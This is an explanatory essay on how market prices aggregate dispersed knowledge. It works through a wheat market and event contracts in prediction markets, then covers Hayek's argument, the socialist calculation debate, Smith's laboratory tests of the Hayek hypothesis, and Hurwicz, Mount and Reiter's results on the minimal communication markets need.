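# Prices as aggregators of information: Hayek, Hurwicz and markets in forecasts

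## Markets in goods and markets in forecasts

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election or a central bank cutting its interest rate. People trade the contracts for money, and observers read the prices as forecasts. They usually defend this reading with an older argument about markets in ordinary goods. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices make use of dispersed knowledge, meaning facts relevant to a decision that are scattered among many people, none of whom has them all. Leonid Hurwicz and the economists who followed him turned parts of the argument into theorems about communication and incentives. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) cites Hayek's essay among the inspirations for prediction markets.

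For a long time these markets were small. The University of Iowa opened one on the 1988 presidential election, and in the early 2000s it still limited each trader to a position of $500. Trading has since grown. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives, reported in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that volume on the exchanges it registers was more than $25 billion in 2025. Kalshi, one of the two largest venues, handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Most of Kalshi's trade is in sports, and elections are a smaller business. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion in trading on that year's US elections across the two largest venues, compared with $8.5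 billion on the 2024 elections.

### A small wheat market

Suppose four buyers and four sellers of wheat meet. Each buyer wants one tonne and each seller owns one. The buyers value a tonne at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and each would pay up to that value. The sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9, where a seller's cost is the lowest price she would accept for her tonne. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls this the reservation price and treats it as a measure of how much the owner values the good. For example, a farmer with a cost of 7 would rather feed the wheat to her pigs than sell it for 6.50.

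Economists draw a demand curve by ranking buyers from the highest value to the lowest, and a supply curve by ranking sellers from the lowest cost to the highest. With only eight people, we can count the buyers and sellers instead of drawing the curves.

| Price per tonne | Buyers willing to pay it | Sellers willing to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 3 | 1 |
| 5.50 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.50 | 2 | 3 |
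| 8.50 | 1 | 3 |

At 5.50 three buyers want the two tonnes on offer, so whoever would go without has a reason to bid more. At 7.50 three sellers face two buyers, so one seller has a reason to ask less. Buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer only at prices between 6 and 7. Any such price is an equilibrium, meaning a state that nobody has a reason to disturb given what everyone else is doing. Thinking of the English corn exchanges, the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the price might be "tossed hither and thither like a shuttlecock" in the bargaining without ever straying far from this level.

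Two trades take place. At a price of 6.50, the buyers who value wheat at 10 and 8 gain 3.50 and 1.50, and the sellers with costs of 3 and 5 gain 3.50 and 1.50. The total gain is 10. A price of 6.10 would move 0.80 from the two sellers to the two buyers but leave the total unchanged, because the buyers pay what the sellers receive. The total depends only on the traders' values and costs: 10 + 8 − 3 − 5 = 10.

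More trade would not have meant more gain. Suppose the eight had met in pairs on the road into town, the buyer at 10 with the seller at 9, 8 with 7, 6 with 5, and 4 with 3. Each pair could have struck a bargain worth 1, so four tonnes would have changed hands for a total gain of 4. This outcome is not Pareto efficient, because someone could become better off without anyone else becoming worse off. The buyer who values wheat at 4 now has a tonne, and the farmer who values it at 9 has none. If the farmer bought that tonne for 6, both would be better off.

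After the two trades at 6.50, no such deal remains, because everyone who holds wheat values it at 7 or more and everyone without it values it at 6 or less. The outcome is therefore Pareto efficient, which is a modest standard and doesn't measure fairness. It would also be Pareto efficient if the price were 6.10 or 6.90, or if the buyer who got no wheat were the hungriest person in town.

Each person in the market decided whether to trade by comparing the going price with one private number, without needing to know anyone else's. CORE Econ notes that the messages prices carry come from the anonymous dealings of sometimes millions of people, not from individuals sending them. Laboratory experiments support this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts Vernon Smith's 1962 finding that markets with open bids and offers came close to the maximum gains from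 trade almost immediately, even with few traders who knew nothing of each other's values. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people with computer traders that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. These did nearly as well as humans, but did worse when the restriction was removed, so much of the result comes from the rules of trading and rather little from the traders' cleverness.

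Traders need to know just as little when conditions change. If the seller with the lowest cost needs the grain for her own animals, and her cost jumps from 3 to 8, the equilibrium price rises to between 7 and 8 and the farmer with a cost of 7 sells in her place. The others don't need to know whose cost rose or why, which is the point Hayek made about tin.

### A contract at 0.60

Traders have long bought and sold wheat futures as well as wheat itself. A wheat future is a contract to deliver wheat at a given price on a given date. It is the classic example of a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. An event contract pays 1 if a stated event happens and 0 otherwise, with no delivery of goods.

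A "Yes" contract that pays 1 if less than 50 millimetres of rain falls at a named weather station in June might trade at 0.60. The buyer pays 0.60, the seller puts up the other 0.40, and the exchange holds the full 1 until it pays it to one of them. On most platforms, the seller puts up the 0.40 by buying a "No" contract, which pays 1 if at least 50 millimetres falls. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) states that on Polymarket, one of the two large venues, buying Yes at any price *p* is economically the same as selling No at 1 − *p*.

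| Outcome | Buyer of Yes at 0.60 | Seller of Yes at 0.60 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June is dry | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| June is not dry | −0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |

Suppose the buyer's own estimate of the chance of a dry June is *q*. Her expected gain is *q* × 0.40 − (1 − *q*) × 0.60, which simplifies to *q* − 0.60. She expects to profit only if she thinks the chance is above 60%, and the seller expects to profit only if he thinks it is below 60%. People read a price of 0.60 as a forecast of 60% because that price separates willing buyers from willing sellers.

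The calculation from the wheat market also works here, with beliefs in place of values and costs. Suppose four traders put the chance of a dry June at 80%, 70%, 50% and 35%, and each is willing to trade one contract. At any price between 0.50 and 0.70 there are two buyers and two sellers, so 0.60 is an equilibrium. By their own estimates, the buyers expect to gain 0.20 and 0.10, and the sellers 0.10 and 0.25, for a total of 0.65. In the wheat market, everyone who traded received the gain they expected. That cannot happen here, because one side's winnings are the other side's losses. The buyers win 0.80 in total if June is dry, and the sellers win 1.20 in total if it is not.

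Gains and losses still sum to zero if a buyer sells her contract early. Suppose the buyer who paid 0.60 sells to a newcomer at 0.70, making 0.10 whatever the weather. If June is dry, the newcomer makes 0.30 and the original seller loses 0.40. If it is not, the newcomer loses 0.70 and the original seller makes 0.60.

Traders' gains and losses sum to zero only before fees and subsidies. If the exchange charges a fee, the total is negative. A subsidy from an operator who wants the forecast, or interest on the money traders have tied up, can make the total positive. Feil and Nendel (2026) report in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that in July 2026 Polymarket was paying 3.25% a year on eligible positions in certain long-dated markets, including the one on the 2028 presidential election.

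Inferring a belief from a purchase also requires an assumption about attitudes to risk. Most people are risk-averse, so they prefer a sure 50 to a coin toss for 100 or nothing, although the two are worth the same on average. A farmer whose crop would fail in a dry June might pay 0.60 for the rain contract while believing that the chance is only 50%. She would lose 0.10 on average, but she might think the contract worth buying because it pays exactly when she would be short of money. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) therefore equated the price with a probability only for risk-neutral traders, who care only about the average gain. They judged risk neutrality a reasonable assumption for the small sums that people typically wagered at the time, but noted that it can fail when the event affects the traders' wealth. They also warned that "the market" expects things only in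 a manner of speaking, since the market's expectation can differ from the typical trader's.

Not every contract in these markets pays all or nothing. Iowa's 1988 contract paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that a candidate won, so its price reflected the candidate's expected vote share rather than the chance of winning. The standard contract pays 1 or 0, and "event contract" refers to that kind from here on.

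### Private values and common value

Auction theorists distinguish private values, as with the tonne of wheat, from common values, as with the rain contract. When values are private, what a good is worth to each person does not depend on what others know. *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's economics prize, gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where the value to each bidder depends on how much she would enjoy the evening. When the value is common, the good is worth the same to everyone, but each person has only partial information about it. The Academy's example is a raw diamond that several dealers want for what the cut stones will sell for. Each dealer could judge the stone better after seeing the others' estimates, but prefers to keep her own secret.

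The wheat in the example has private values. If the baker who values a tonne at 10 learned that one seller's cost was 3, she might bargain harder, but the tonne would still be worth 10 to her. The rain contract has a common value, because it will pay the same amount, either 1 or 0, to whoever holds it. If someone about to buy it at 0.60 learned that the seller was a meteorologist with a fresh forecast, the buyer would have good reason to reconsider what the contract was worth.

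Real markets don't divide neatly into markets in goods and markets in forecasts. A merchant who buys wheat to resell cares about next month's price, which is the same for every merchant. A farmer who uses a rain contract to insure against a dry June gets protection from it that a speculator does not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe most markets of this kind as a mix of risk sharing, fun and information.

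### Two ways to run the trading

Most of the money in prediction markets today passes through order books. An order book lists the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell, and a trade takes place when someone accepts one of these offers. If the best offer to buy the rain contract is at 0.58 and the best offer to sell is at 0.61, a newcomer in a hurry can buy at 0.61 or sell at 0.58, while a patient one can post an offer at 0.59 and wait. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes how Kalshi works this way, with prices from $0.01 to $0.99. The exchange matches traders with one another and doesn't take a side in the trade. Order books work less well when few people are interested, because a trader who knows something may find nobody to trade with.

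An automated market maker removes that difficulty. It is a program that always quotes a price, so even a lone trader can buy or sell at any hour. Purchases raise the price and sales lower it, according to a formula that the operator fixes in advance. To keep the market open, the operator accepts that the program can lose money to better-informed traders, though never more than a known maximum.

Feil and Nendel point out that news can move the price in an order book without a sale, because people can withdraw or change the offers they have posted, whereas with an automated market maker somebody has to trade first. When Chen and Pennock wrote in 2010, one kind of automated market maker was the standard choice for prediction markets inside companies such as Yahoo! and Microsoft. Polymarket also began with an automated market maker and changed to an order book in late 2022. Aldridge sees this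 as part of a general pattern, in which a subsidised market maker is worth its cost while traders are scarce and becomes unnecessary once there are enough of them to quote prices to each other.

### The question

The knowledge forecasters need is dispersed. Chen and Pennock give the example of seasonal influenza, where doctors, laboratory microbiologists, pharmacists and the sick themselves each know something about the outbreak. A market in contracts on its size would give all of them a reason to trade on what they know, and would combine the result into one public number. Such a market clearly resembles the wheat market. When the CFTC proposed new rules for event contracts in June 2026, it counted the information in their prices as a benefit to the public. It approved a final rule on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated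 Activities* (2026).

A wheat market exists to move wheat to the people who value it most, and the price is a by-product. In a prediction market, Chen and Pennock write, trade is "a means to an end, not an end in itself", and the end is the price. The traders' money gains sum to zero, and the value of a contract to each trader depends on what the others know. These differences raise the question of whether an argument made about wheat applies to contracts on events.

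## Hayek's argument that prices put dispersed knowledge to use

Hayek developed his argument during a dispute about whether a socialist state that owned every factory and mine could decide sensibly how to use them if they had no market prices.

### Planning without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns all the means of production and gives its citizens coupons for consumer goods. People would still trade these goods with one another, and if one cigar came to exchange for five cigarettes, officials would have to respect that rate when they handed out tobacco. Consumer goods would therefore have prices, but machines and raw materials would not, because the state would never sell them. Planners choosing between copper and steel pipes could list the ore, fuel and labour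 that each kind required, but they would have no common unit for adding these up, so they could not tell which pipes were cheaper to make.

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had described a system of equations whose solution would supply the missing values, though he thought nobody could solve it in practice. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid solving the equations. As Jacek Kochanowicz explains in the 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, consumers in Lange's scheme buy what they like in a free market. Managers of state firms minimize costs and choose their output so that the cost of one more unit equals its price. A Central Planning Board sets the prices of inputs by trial and error, raising a price when there is a shortage and lowering it when there is a surplus. Abba Lerner defended a similar arrangement, and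 economists often call the scheme the Lange–Lerner solution.

Trial and error would work in the small wheat market described earlier. The board would raise a price of 5.50 and lower one of 7.50, and would settle between 6 and 7, as the bargaining did, without learning what a tonne was worth to anybody. Lange was confident enough to suggest that a statue of Mises should stand in the great hall of the Central Planning Board, in thanks for making socialists face the problem.

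By this point the two sides agreed that an economy needs prices and that whoever sets a price need not know each person's circumstances. They disagreed about whether a board could find the right prices for a whole economy and keep them right. In a 1940 reply, Hayek argued that the state would need many inspectors to check the managers' calculations, and he asked what would stop managers from cheating. His better-known objection, which he had begun to develop a few years earlier, was about knowledge.

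### Plans that fit together

Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, argued that to say a whole society is in equilibrium means that people's plans are compatible. For example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses while future buyers save up to buy them. If they are all preparing for the same number of houses, they can all carry out their plans. Otherwise, some of them will be disappointed and have to change their plans.

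Economists usually assumed that everyone in a market already knew the relevant facts. Hayek objected that this assumption makes equilibrium true by definition. He thought economists should explain how people who each know only a little come to act as if someone had coordinated them. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of labour.

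Hayek admitted that economists were "still pretty much in the dark" about when and how people's expectations become more accurate. He also pointed out that plans can fit together because some people never get the chance to learn facts that would have changed their minds, so an equilibrium can last without being a good one. Prices play only a small part in this paper. Hayek thought economists had paid too much attention to whether people know prices and too little to how they learn what goods are available and what they can do with them.

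### The argument of 1945

Prices became central to Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He began by imagining a person who knows every resource, every possible use and everyone's preferences. That person could work out how to use the resources by logic alone. No such person exists, so the problem for a real society is how to use knowledge that no one has in full.

Much of this knowledge is what Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of a machine that stands idle for part of the week, or of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. Hayek thought such facts as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques, but only if the people who know them make the decisions that depend on them or willingly help whoever does.

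Such facts also go out of date quickly. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that even a large factory keeps running because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. A central board would have to work from statistics, and statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, which may discard the details a decision depends on. Hayek concluded that "the man on the spot" should make the decision.

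The person on the spot, by contrast, knows her own workshop well but very little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that she needs to know little more. She doesn't need to know why one size of screw has become scarce, only how much harder it has become to get compared with the other things she might use or make.

Hayek returned to the imaginary planner who has all the data to explain how one number could be enough. Even this planner would give each resource a number showing its importance across all its uses, and would respond to small changes by comparing these numbers instead of recalculating the whole economy. Hayek argued that prices can serve as these numbers when knowledge is spread among many people who each know a little.

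Hayek's example was tin. Suppose that a mine closes somewhere in the world, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, say from $20 to $26 a kilogram. A canner can replace each kilogram of tin with lacquer for $23, while a maker of solder has no substitute for less than $40. Both used tin at the old price, but at $26 the canner switches to lacquer and the solder maker keeps using tin. The remaining tin goes where it is hardest to replace, although neither of them knows why tin became scarcer or what the other's costs are. A planner would have to know both costs to get the same result by giving orders.

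The canner's new demand also raises the price of lacquer, so other users of lacquer look for substitutes. Most of the people who adjust never learn what started the changes. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, published by the Santa Fe Institute's press, describes a price in Hayek's account as both a message and a motivation. The canner learns from the price that tin is scarcer, and she also gains 3 for every kilogram she gives up.

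### Three claims

People cite this argument in support of several ideas. One is that much knowledge of time and place cannot be passed to a centre. In 1945 Hayek supported this mainly by pointing to how quickly such facts change and how much detail statistics leave out. He went further in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture that appeared in English in 2002. There he argued that much of what people know is an ability to notice certain things, rather than a stock of facts they could list for a government agency. People can use this ability only once the market has shown them what others want and how urgently.

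Machine learning may weaken this claim. Software can track every sale in every shop and base its predictions on details that a statistician in 1945 would have averaged away. Hayek accepted in 1968 that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were at a central point and "could be entered into a computer". His point about noticing is harder to answer with better records, because nobody can hand over the result of a search that nobody has yet had a reason to make.

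Another claim, illustrated by the tin example, is that a user can learn enough from the price to act well without knowing why it changed. This requires prices that are free to move, and Hayek granted that the system works less well as they become more rigid. The user must also have knowledge of her own to combine with the price, as the canner does when she compares 26 with the cost of lacquer. And the reason for the price rise must make no difference to her. Hurwicz later made part of this claim exact by measuring how much a market has to communicate.

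The third claim is that competition produces knowledge that would not otherwise exist. In the 1968 lecture Hayek compared markets with sporting events and examinations, which would be pointless if we knew the results in advance. In his view, people learn even which goods are scarce, and how valuable they are, only through competition. Much of this learning happens when a firm that has misjudged what people want loses money and changes its plans. The claim goes beyond the tin example, in which somebody already knew about the mine and the canner already knew the cost of lacquer.

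### What Hayek did not claim

In Hayek's 1945 essay, the price of tin reflects how valuable tin is compared with other things, given its uses and supply. Hayek did not claim that a price is a forecast or a probability. No later event could show that 26 was the wrong price, the way a wet June settles a bet on a dry one. Expectations affect the price, since a merchant who thinks a mine will close next month will pay more for tin today. But the price also depends on stocks, costs and demand, so nobody could work out the chance of a closure from the price alone.

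Hayek came closest to the subject of forecasting in 1937, when he wrote that equilibrium means correct foresight, in the sense that each person correctly expects what the others intend to do and all of them expect the same outside events. He offered this as a definition and left open how far people ever achieve it. In his 1968 lecture, he warned that economists' theory of markets can predict the general kind of order that will result but not particular events.

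Hayek also allowed in the 1945 essay that a well-chosen group of experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them. Forecasts of rainfall or epidemics rely partly on such knowledge, so by his argument markets have less of an advantage in making them than in filling half-empty steamers.

Hayek's claims for the price system as a whole were comparative. He said only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features of the existing system, such as people's freedom to choose their work and so use their own knowledge. He thought people's adjustments to prices were probably never perfect, and he denied claiming that the best possible system had grown up by some miracle.

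### Tests with private values

Hayek doubted that experiments could tell economists much about competition. He argued in 1968 that when we need competition to discover facts, we don't know those facts ourselves, so we can't check how many it has missed. If the experimenter knows all the facts beforehand, he thought, the result is of little interest.

Other economists were less pessimistic. Vernon Smith had gathered a large body of laboratory results since his trading experiments of 1962. In *Markets as Economizers of Information*, Smith (1982) used the name "Hayek hypothesis" for the prediction that traders can realise the gains from trade even though their knowledge is scattered, nobody directs the market and they don't simply take prices as given. He compared it with the view that markets work well only with so many traders that none can affect the price, and with the view that traders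 need complete knowledge of supply and demand.

In a typical experiment of this kind, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value and pays her the difference between that value and the price at which she buys. A buyer with a value of $16 who pays $13.50 earns $2.50. Each seller gets a private cost and earns the difference between the price and that cost. Because the experimenter knows every value and cost, she can calculate the largest possible total gain and the share of it that the traders obtained. Economists call this share the efficiency of the market. The wheat traders who met in pairs on the road gained 4 of a possible 10, an efficiency of 40%.

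Smith found strong support for the Hayek hypothesis. Many of the experiments used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can both propose prices. The double auction was already known to be robust when Smith, Williams and colleagues (1982), in *Competitive Market Institutions*, ran 48 experiments comparing it with auctions by sealed bids and offers. Kimbrough and Smyth (2018) found in *Testing the boundaries of the double auction* that double-auction prices still reached the competitive level when traders knew one another's values and costs, but consistently moved away from it when traders had market power.

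In *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, published in PLOS ONE, Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht looked for evidence from outside the laboratory. They relied heavily on experiments that the economist John List ran at sports memorabilia conventions. Twelve dealers acted as sellers at their own tables, and twelve collectors walked around and bargained with them. They traded a uniform good. Each buyer was assigned a value for it and each seller a cost, and each trader knew only her own. In one version, the full gains from trade required the seven buyers with values above $13 to trade with the seven sellers with costs below $14. Each group played five rounds in about an hour. List also ran the experiment with children under 13, and in a related experiment, four sellers held the whole supply, with three units each.

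| Traders | Average share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|
| Adults, all five rounds | 90% |
| Adults, rounds three to five | 95% |
| Adults, with four sellers of three units each | 94% to 98%, depending on the round |
| Children, all rounds | 69% |
| Children, last two rounds | 87% |
| Children who already traded often | 89% |

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues note that Hayek never said what number counts as a large share, and that experimenters informally use 90% or more. They also cite a theorem that explains why so few traders can be enough. In a simple model, two active buyers and two active sellers produce the competitive outcome, though the model treats traders as if they had complete information.

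Some of the results counted against Hayek's argument. In one set of sessions, the four sellers could meet privately beforehand and agree to keep prices high. Efficiency averaged 86% when the experimenters announced the exact price of each trade and 91% when they added random error to the announcements, probably because the error made it harder for sellers to catch anyone who undercut the agreement. The difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that more price information does not always help. Experience also had mixed effects. Efficiency was 93% with experienced buyers and inexperienced sellers but 82% when both sides were experienced, although List ran only one session of each kind.

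These experiments answer part of Hayek's complaint about testing. The experimenter knows all the values but the traders don't, so high efficiency shows that people can trade well without any of them seeing the whole market. It is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. Beckmann and Werding (1994), in *Markets and the Use of Knowledge*, point out that Smith reduced the hypothesis to the claim that markets exhaust the gains from trade, leaving out the discovery of new knowledge. The PLOS ONE study also didn't test markets against a price-setting board, so the experiments don't settle Hayek's argument with Lange.

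The main tests of the Hayek hypothesis concern private values, so buyers could learn nothing from other traders about what the good was worth to them. Other experiments study traders who hold clues about a common payoff. In another of List's experiments, buyers did depend on what sellers knew. He sent buyers to offer dealers either a low or a high price for an item of a given quality, and an inexperienced buyer would find that quality hard to judge. Before an independent grading service existed, dealers supplied low quality whatever the offer. Once grading was available, local dealers supplied better quality for more money, but dealers from elsewhere, who were less likely to meet the same customers again, did not.

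### Reading the price as a clue

The tin in Hayek's example is not a purely private-value good, because a user can store it and sell it later. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi based an objection on this kind of behaviour in 2017. They argued that if prices carry information, people have a reason to look for more of it in them, which may destabilise the market.

Suppose the canner sees the price of tin rise from 20 to 26 and infers that it will soon reach 30. If storing a kilogram until then costs 1, she saves 3 per kilogram by buying now, so she fills her warehouse instead of using less tin. Other users see the price rise further and do the same. Their hoarding now accounts for part of the price, but a newcomer cannot tell this from the price alone. She would need to know whether a mine had closed or other users had panicked, which is the sort of cause Hayek thought she could ignore.

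A defender can reply that storage is often useful. If tin will be scarcer next month, the canner is saving some for when people will need it more. If she is wrong, she will have to sell her stock at a loss, so she has reason to be careful. This works well when people buy on independent information about mines and demand, and less well when they are mostly reacting to one another.

A contributor to Liberty Matters (2017), an online discussion series, accused Bowles, Kirman and Sethi of the "nirvana fallacy", which means condemning a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one. The three economists agreed with much of Hayek's criticism of equilibrium theory and objected mainly to the free-market policies he drew from his view of markets. On policy the accusation has some force, since a government that tried to stop the hoarding would also have to guess whether the shortage was real.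 Hayek made a similar point in 1968, when he said that we should compare markets with the other available methods and not with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. But the accusation does not support the claim that users of tin never need to know why its price has risen, because the reason matters a great deal to them once they buy in the hope of a higher price later.

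## Hurwicz's measure of how much a market must communicate

Hayek argued that a user of tin needs to know little more than its price, but he did not work out how much information a whole market must communicate or prove that no other arrangement could work with less. Leonid Hurwicz found a way to treat both questions mathematically. He had learned from people on each side of the planning dispute. In a comment on *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (Kirzner, 1984), he recalled attending Hayek's classes in London in 1938–39 and Mises's seminar in Geneva, and he named Lange as another influence.

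### Environments and mechanisms

Hurwicz began by separating an economy's environment from its mechanism, as Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) recount in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*. The environment is the facts of the economy, including the goods each person starts with, everyone's preferences and what firms can produce. The mechanism is the set of rules under which people trade. A competitive market is one mechanism among many, and Lange's planning board is another, so an economist can ask how each would perform in the same environment.

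The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design traces the definition of a mechanism to Hurwicz's work of 1960. In a mechanism, people send messages to one another or to a message centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome, such as an allocation of goods. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, applies this definition to trade. The message space is the set of messages people may send. A response rule determines which message a person sends, given her own preferences and what she has heard of others' messages. The outcome function turns everyone's messages into trades. In a market, a person hears the prices and replies with the amounts she wants to buy and sell.

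Dispersed knowledge enters the model through the response rule. The canner's reply may depend on the price of tin and her own cost of lacquer, but not on the solder maker's costs, which she doesn't know.

### Announcing a proposal and checking it

Real bargaining can go through many rounds, which makes it hard to analyse. Hurwicz and his successors studied a simpler task, which Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, calls verification. An oracle who knows everyone's preferences tries to convince an outsider who doesn't know them that some allocation is Pareto efficient. The oracle announces a message, and each person accepts or rejects it based only on her own characteristics. If everyone accepts, this must prove that the allocation is efficient.

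In the wheat market with eight traders, the oracle could announce a price of 6.50 and name the two buyers and two sellers who trade. The buyer who values a tonne at 8 accepts because she gains by buying. The farmer with a cost of 7 accepts being left out because she would rather keep her wheat than sell it at 6.50. Once all eight have accepted, the outsider knows that everyone who ends up with wheat values it at 6.50 or more and everyone without it values it at 6.50 or less. The outsider can therefore conclude that no further deal would make both sides better off, without learning any trader's exact value or cost.

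Let *A*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) be the set of messages that person *i* accepts when her characteristics are *e*ᵢ. A message *m* is an equilibrium if every person accepts it, and the outcome function *h* gives the resulting allocation *h*(*m*). The mechanism succeeds if every environment has at least one equilibrium message and every equilibrium message leads to an efficient allocation.

### Counting the numbers

Suppose that *n* people trade *l* infinitely divisible goods, and that everyone knows what each person starts with. In a competitive market, the oracle's message consists of prices and trades.

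Only the ratios between prices matter, because doubling every price leaves everyone able to afford the same things. We can therefore set one price to 1, which leaves *l* − 1 prices to announce. A person's trade lists how much of each good she gains or gives up. What she gives up must be worth as much as what she gets, so *l* − 1 amounts determine the last one. The trades must also balance across people, so the last person's trade follows from everyone else's. That leaves (*n* − 1)(*l* − 1) amounts to announce. The total is

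(*l* − 1) + (*n* − 1)(*l* − 1) = *n*(*l* − 1).

With three people and two goods, the formula gives 3. Suppose a baker, a weaver and a farmer trade wheat and cloth. The oracle announces that a tonne of wheat costs 2 metres of cloth, that the baker buys 2 tonnes and that the weaver buys 1. The rest of the table follows from these three numbers.

| Person | Wheat (tonnes) | Cloth (metres) |
|---|---|---|
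| Baker | +2 | −4 |
| Weaver | +1 | −2 |
| Farmer | −3 | +6 |

With 100 people and 10 goods, the message contains 9 prices and 99 × 9 = 891 trades, or 900 numbers in total. Describing everyone's preferences in full would take far more, because preferences cover every possible combination of goods, and in general no finite list of numbers can describe them.

Maskin instead counts the numbers each person sends and receives. Each trader reports *l* − 1 amounts and receives *l* − 1 prices, so with 10 goods she sends 9 numbers and receives 9, however many traders there are. This count comes closest to Hayek's remark about how little each participant needs to know.

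The prices let the outsider conclude that no other division of the goods would be better for everyone. Each person accepts only if no other trade she could afford would suit her better. If another division were better for everyone, each person's new bundle would have to cost more than she could afford. The new bundles together would then cost more than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because they are made up of those same goods.

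### Why fewer numbers are not enough

So far the count shows only that *n*(*l* − 1) numbers are enough for a market. To prove that no mechanism can work with fewer, economists consider people with Cobb-Douglas preferences, who spend a fixed share of their wealth on each good whatever the prices. A person's shares add up to 1, so *l* − 1 numbers describe her preferences and *n*(*l* − 1) describe everyone's. If no two of these economies can share a message, the message space must have at least *n*(*l* − 1) dimensions.

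A small example shows why two of these economies cannot share a message. Suppose a baker and a weaver divide 10 tonnes of wheat and 10 metres of cloth equally. In economy A, both would spend half their wealth on wheat. With 5 tonnes and 5 metres each, both value a little extra wheat at one metre of cloth per tonne, so they have no reason to trade and the equal split is efficient. In economy B, both would spend two thirds of their wealth on wheat, and both value a little extra wheat at two metres of cloth per tonne. They again agree, so the equal split is efficient here too.

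Suppose a mechanism used one message, leading to the equal split, for both economies. The baker from economy A and the weaver from economy B each accept it by looking only at their own preferences, so they would also accept it if they were paired with each other. The equal split would then be inefficient, because both would gain if the baker sold the weaver a tonne of wheat for 1.5 metres of cloth. The baker ranks bundles by wheat times cloth, which would rise from 25 to 26. The weaver ranks them by wheat squared times cloth, which would rise from 125 to 126.

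The same thing happens with any two different Cobb-Douglas economies. If they shared a message, everyone in both would have to be willing to trade the goods at the same rates, or some mixture of the two economies would end up with an inefficient allocation. But we can calculate a person's shares from what she holds and the rates at which she would trade, so the two economies would have to be identical.

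The proof has to exclude a rule that always gives everything to the same person. This allocation is Pareto efficient, because any change would make that person worse off, and it requires no communication.

### Packing many numbers into one

Counting the numbers a market must communicate is of little use if one number can encode two. For example, we can alternate the digits of 0.27 and 0.81 to get 0.2871, and anyone who knows the method can recover both. The same method would combine all 900 numbers into one very long decimal, so the message space would have a single dimension.

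This works only if nobody makes even a small mistake. Alternating the digits of 0.5000 and 0.5000 gives 0.55000000. Someone who misreads this as 0.54999999 will recover 0.5999 and 0.4999, so an error of 0.00000001 in the combined number changes the first number by almost 0.1.

Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, who proved the result in 1974, therefore added a continuity condition. Roughly, a small change in the environment must not force a large jump in the message. Alternating digits breaks this condition. If the first number rises from 0.4999 to 0.5000 while the second stays at 0.5000, the packed number jumps from 0.45909090 to 0.55000000.

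The condition also rules out some sensible mechanisms. Suppose one of two people announces what an indivisible object is worth to her, and the other then names who should have it. Their messages contain one real number and one yes-or-no answer, but the answer flips when their values cross. Segal notes that insisting on continuity would require two real numbers here, which overstates how much they need to communicate. In 2004 he and Noam Nisan proposed measuring the distance between two messages by how different the environments are in which people would accept them. By that measure, nearly identical packed numbers can be far apart, so packing doesn't reduce the measured amount of communication, and the mechanism with the yes-or-no answer is allowed.

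### The theorems

Mount and Reiter's theorem, which Hurwicz also proved in a 1977 paper, applies to people who trade fixed stocks of divisible goods and care only about their own consumption. Their preferences must be convex, meaning that someone who likes two bundles equally likes any mixture of them at least as much. Values must be private, and each person must respond only to her own characteristics. Under these assumptions and the continuity condition, any mechanism that always reaches a Pareto efficient allocation without giving everything to one person needs a message space of at least *n*(*l* − 1) dimensions, which is exactly the number the competitive mechanism needs.

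The theorem leaves room for other mechanisms of the same size. Jordan (1982), in *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely*, ruled them out by also requiring that nobody end up worse off than they started. He proved that, given some regularity conditions, the competitive mechanism is then the only one with a message space of the smallest possible dimension. The requirement excludes, for example, a mechanism in which a government redistributes everyone's goods according to a fixed rule and then lets people trade at competitive prices. That would take no more numbers, but it would leave some people worse off than before. Tian (2004), in *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism*, extended the minimum to convex economies with production.

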